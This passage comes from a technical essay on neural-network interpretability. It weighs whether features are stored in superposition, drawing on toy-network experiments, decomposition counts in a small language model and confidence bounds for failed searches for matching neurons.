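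Facts may work similarly. The "John" neuron that Shone and Dunlap describe supplies part of the answer for two unrelated facts, so a search for a neuron representing either whole fact would miss it. A neuron can also be broader than the features it is tested against, as when a neuron that responds to weekdays in general is tested only against individual days.

These explanations predict different results in further tests:

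| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| The features aren't the model's own | Probes fail where a feature and its usual cues come apart |
| The features lie along other axes, without superposition | The layer has no more features than neurons, and one linear map recovers them all without interference |
| The code is nonlinear | Linear probes fail, small nonlinear ones succeed, and the model's later layers use the result |
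| Neurons hold parts or families of features | A few neurons with clear partial or broader meanings identify each feature together |
| Superposition | The model uses more feature directions than there are neurons, and activating two features that rarely occur together causes errors that grow with their overlap |

A nonlinear probe needs the extra check on later layers because the probe, rather than the model, may be computing the feature. In the two-neuron example, a probe can learn to detect "exactly one active" even if the model never uses that combination. Counting features would also require a complete list of them, which nobody has for a language model. Researchers can make such a list for a small artificial network, but even there they have mistaken something else for superposition.

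### One hundred functions and fifty neurons

In 2025, Dan Braun and others built a toy network that seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. Its input is a list of 100 numbers, most of them zero, and its task includes applying ReLU to each. A network without superposition could give one neuron to each of 50 numbers and ignore the rest. On nonzero inputs, it would make no error for those 50 numbers and an average squared error of 1/6 for the others, so its overall average would be 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network had a lower error, and it used a combination of neurons for every number.

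Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the improvement to a side effect of the design. The network stored its 100 inputs along random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions. These directions overlap slightly, so each input leaked into the outputs for the others. The MLP could reduce the total error by cancelling some of the leaks, without computing all 100 functions. Its real training target was

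y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M contains the corrections for the leaks.

When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network no longer beat the error of 0.083. Its advantage grew with the size of M, up to a point. They also removed M from a network trained with it and continued the training, and the advantage disappeared at once. So M did more than help training find a good way to compute the 100 functions. The neurons' read and write vectors also lay mostly in a 50-dimensional subspace determined by M. The explanation is incomplete, though, because a network they built by hand from M alone beat 0.083 but did worse than the trained one.

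This network's low error came from the leaks, although its neurons did respond to mixtures of the inputs. A search for one neuron per function would have failed, and since there were twice as many functions as neurons, a researcher could easily have concluded that the network computed them in superposition.

In a follow-up, *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) got a similar network to do what the original had seemed to do. They removed M and trained the network to minimise the fourth power of the error instead of its square. The fourth power penalises large errors more heavily. Suppose one network has errors of 0 on half of the functions and 1 on the rest, while another has an error of 0.8 on all of them. The first has the lower average squared error (0.5 against 0.64), but the second has the lower average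 fourth power (0.41 against 0.5).

The network learned half of the functions and ignored the others when trained with squared error, but learned all 100 about equally well when trained with the fourth power of the error. Its loss was then about 26 times lower than that of the best network without superposition that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim considered. The network used five to seven neurons for each function, and each neuron for 10 to 12 functions. To check that these sets of neurons identified the functions, they moved the activations for one function onto the neurons of another that used the same number. The largest output was then always that of the second function. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 gave the same kind of solution.

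A search for single neurons would fail here too, because a neuron that responds equally to 11 equally rare features has a correlation of only about 0.30 with each. The search would give a negative result for both the original network and the new one, but only the new one computes 100 functions in superposition. The comparison also shows that the training loss can determine which solution a network reaches. The toy networks don't show which solution to expect in language models, which train on cross-entropy rather than either of these losses.

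### Linsefors's argument about the residual stream

In November 2026, Linsefors claimed that superposition belongs in the residual stream and not in MLP neurons. This claim covers only well-trained networks that are close to full capacity, since a network with spare capacity does not have to compress anything.

The stream needs compression more because it has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. Llama 3.1 8B has one stream dimension for every 112 neurons. The neurons' write vectors therefore have to overlap in the stream, but each neuron could still represent exactly one feature.

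A rough calculation shows how interference could build up if every layer used superposition. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/64 in magnitude. If 100 other features are active at equal strength, they typically interfere with a given feature by about 10/64, or 16% of its own strength. A single layer can tolerate that, but if each of 32 layers added a new error of this size and nothing removed the errors, the total would reach about 88%.

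Removing these errors is possible in principle. Adler and Shavit, who also worked on feature channel coding, describe a method in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024). Each of m features gets a random set of neurons, and a later step reads a feature by averaging over its set. Present features give 1 or slightly more, and absent ones give values close to 0, so a threshold of ½ separates them. The number of neurons needed grows like √m × log m. For a million features this is about 14,000, apart from a constant factor, which is close to the 14,336 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. But removing the errors takes extra ReLU steps, which may require more computation than superposition saves, as Linsefors expects. The existence of such a method also doesn't show that training would find it.

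In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) agree with Linsefors about the stream. Because features share its limited dimensions, two features that never interact on real text can still have a large weight between them. But they also describe neurons as polysemantic, each contributing to several features depending on the context. They assume this and don't test it in this study.

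The only measurement Linsefors uses comes from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026). Its method, VPD, splits each weight matrix into a sum of components, each with one read vector and one write vector. Training favours components that matter on few tokens and can be switched off in any combination on the rest. The model studied has 67 million parameters and four layers of 3,072 neurons each, or 12,288 in total.

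VPD could have used 38,912 components but kept only 9,972 active, including those in attention. In the second layer, 386 active components were in attention and 462 were in the two MLP matrices. The layer has 3,072 neurons, far more than the number of active MLP components. Allowing anywhere from half to four times as many components hardly changed how many were active, so the limit on components doesn't explain the low count.

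There are several reasons to doubt that this count rules out superposition:

- **A component isn't necessarily one feature.** Braun and colleagues describe a component in the first MLP that responds to female names and other text about women, but also to unrelated contexts, some of them scientific.
- **The number of neurons is a generous comparison.** Each MLP matrix connects 3,072 neurons to a stream with 768 dimensions, so 768 components are always enough to rebuild it exactly, however many features it handles. VPD's preference for rarely used components should push the number higher if features share them, but nobody knows how reliably it does so.
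- **The decomposition loses information.** When Braun and colleagues kept only the components that VPD marked as important for each token, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02. The original model had already reached that level after about a tenth of its training. The missing parts may include rare features, which are the easiest to store in superposition.
- **The model may have had room to spare.** If 460 components really do capture the second layer's MLP, the layer may not be near full capacity, and then it isn't a test of Linsefors's claim.

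The count is some evidence against the layer having many more features than neurons. A stronger test would apply the same method to networks with known superposition, such as the one with 50 neurons, and check whether the method finds all 100 functions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to use their network for such tests.

### Specialised neurons without a shortage of neurons

In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) propose a theory of why neurons might match features. They trained MLPs with one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons on artificial data from 25 clusters. Each cluster has one direction that identifies it and another that determines the right answer within it. For example, the answer might depend on the 26th input in one cluster and on the 27th in another. The networks never received the cluster labels.

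Abedsoltan and colleagues counted a neuron as specialised if its weight vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the plane containing one cluster's two directions. In gated networks, both the gate and up vectors had to meet this threshold for the same cluster. They then checked whether more than half of the neuron's squared activation came from that cluster. The last column of the table is the product of the two percentages. ReGLU is a gated MLP that uses ReLU where SwiGLU uses SiLU.

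| Type of MLP | Active neurons | Specialised | Specialised neurons that respond mostly to their own cluster | Active neurons that pass both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 16% | 66% | 10% |
| GELU | 431 | 78% | 46% | 36% |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44% | 96% | 42% |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 58% | 72% | 41% |

When the researchers randomised the directions of the weights, essentially no neurons counted as specialised, so training produced matches that chance would not. In their theory, specialisation also reduces the number of examples needed to learn the task when there are many clusters. An MLP can learn it from a number of examples that grows only as a power of the number of clusters, while methods that use a single small set of directions for all clusters need a number that grows faster than any power.

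Most of the active neurons in every network failed at least one of the tests. A shortage of neurons can't explain this, because the layer had far more neurons than clusters. In the SwiGLU network, about 100 neurons passed both tests, or roughly four per cluster, so a search that starts from clusters could succeed even though one that starts from neurons would mostly fail. The clusters were well separated and the data artificial, so the percentages don't carry over to language models.

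### The bound a failed search gives

A failed search does support a limit on how many features have matching neurons. Suppose a share p of all the features on a list have one, and the search finds a real match with probability r. If a researcher draws n features at random and independently, the chance of finding no match is

(1 − rp)ⁿ

Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper limit for p with 95% confidence:

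p = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / r, or about 3/(nr)

| Features tested, with no match found | If the search never misses | If it misses half of the matches |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 19% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% |

If a search finds no matching neuron for any of 300 features from a list, fewer than about 1% of the features on the list have one, or fewer than about 2% if the search misses half of the matches that exist.

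The researcher has to estimate r, for example with planted neurons. If the search finds 100 of 200 planted neurons, the 95% confidence interval for r is about 43% to 57%. Using the low end raises the limit for 300 features from 2.0% to 2.3%. Real matches may also be harder to find than planted ones, which would raise the limit further.

The features must also be independent. If the 300 features consist of 50 groups of six near-synonyms, and either all or none of the features in a group have matches, the sample contains only 50 independent features. The limit is then 5.8%, even if the search never misses a match.

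The bound applies only to the model, layers and list of features that the researcher sampled from, and to the test's definition of a match. For example, if the 300 features are a random sample from a dictionary for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the result covers that dictionary, but not features the dictionary lacks or layer 23. If the researcher chose the 300 by hand because they seemed interesting, the result covers only those 300.

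What the bound measures also depends on how the researcher samples features. If every dictionary feature is equally likely to be drawn, the bound is on the share of features. If the researcher draws a random token and then one of the features active on it, common features are drawn more often, so the bound is on the share of activations. These shares can differ greatly, as they did for neuron features in the later layers of Gemma 3 4B.

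Finally, a small share of a dictionary's features can be enough to match a large share of a layer's neurons. In a dictionary of 262,144 features, 1% is about 2,600, enough to give a quarter of the 10,240 neurons in a layer of Gemma 3 4B a separate match. In a dictionary of a million features, 1% would be enough for nearly all the neurons.
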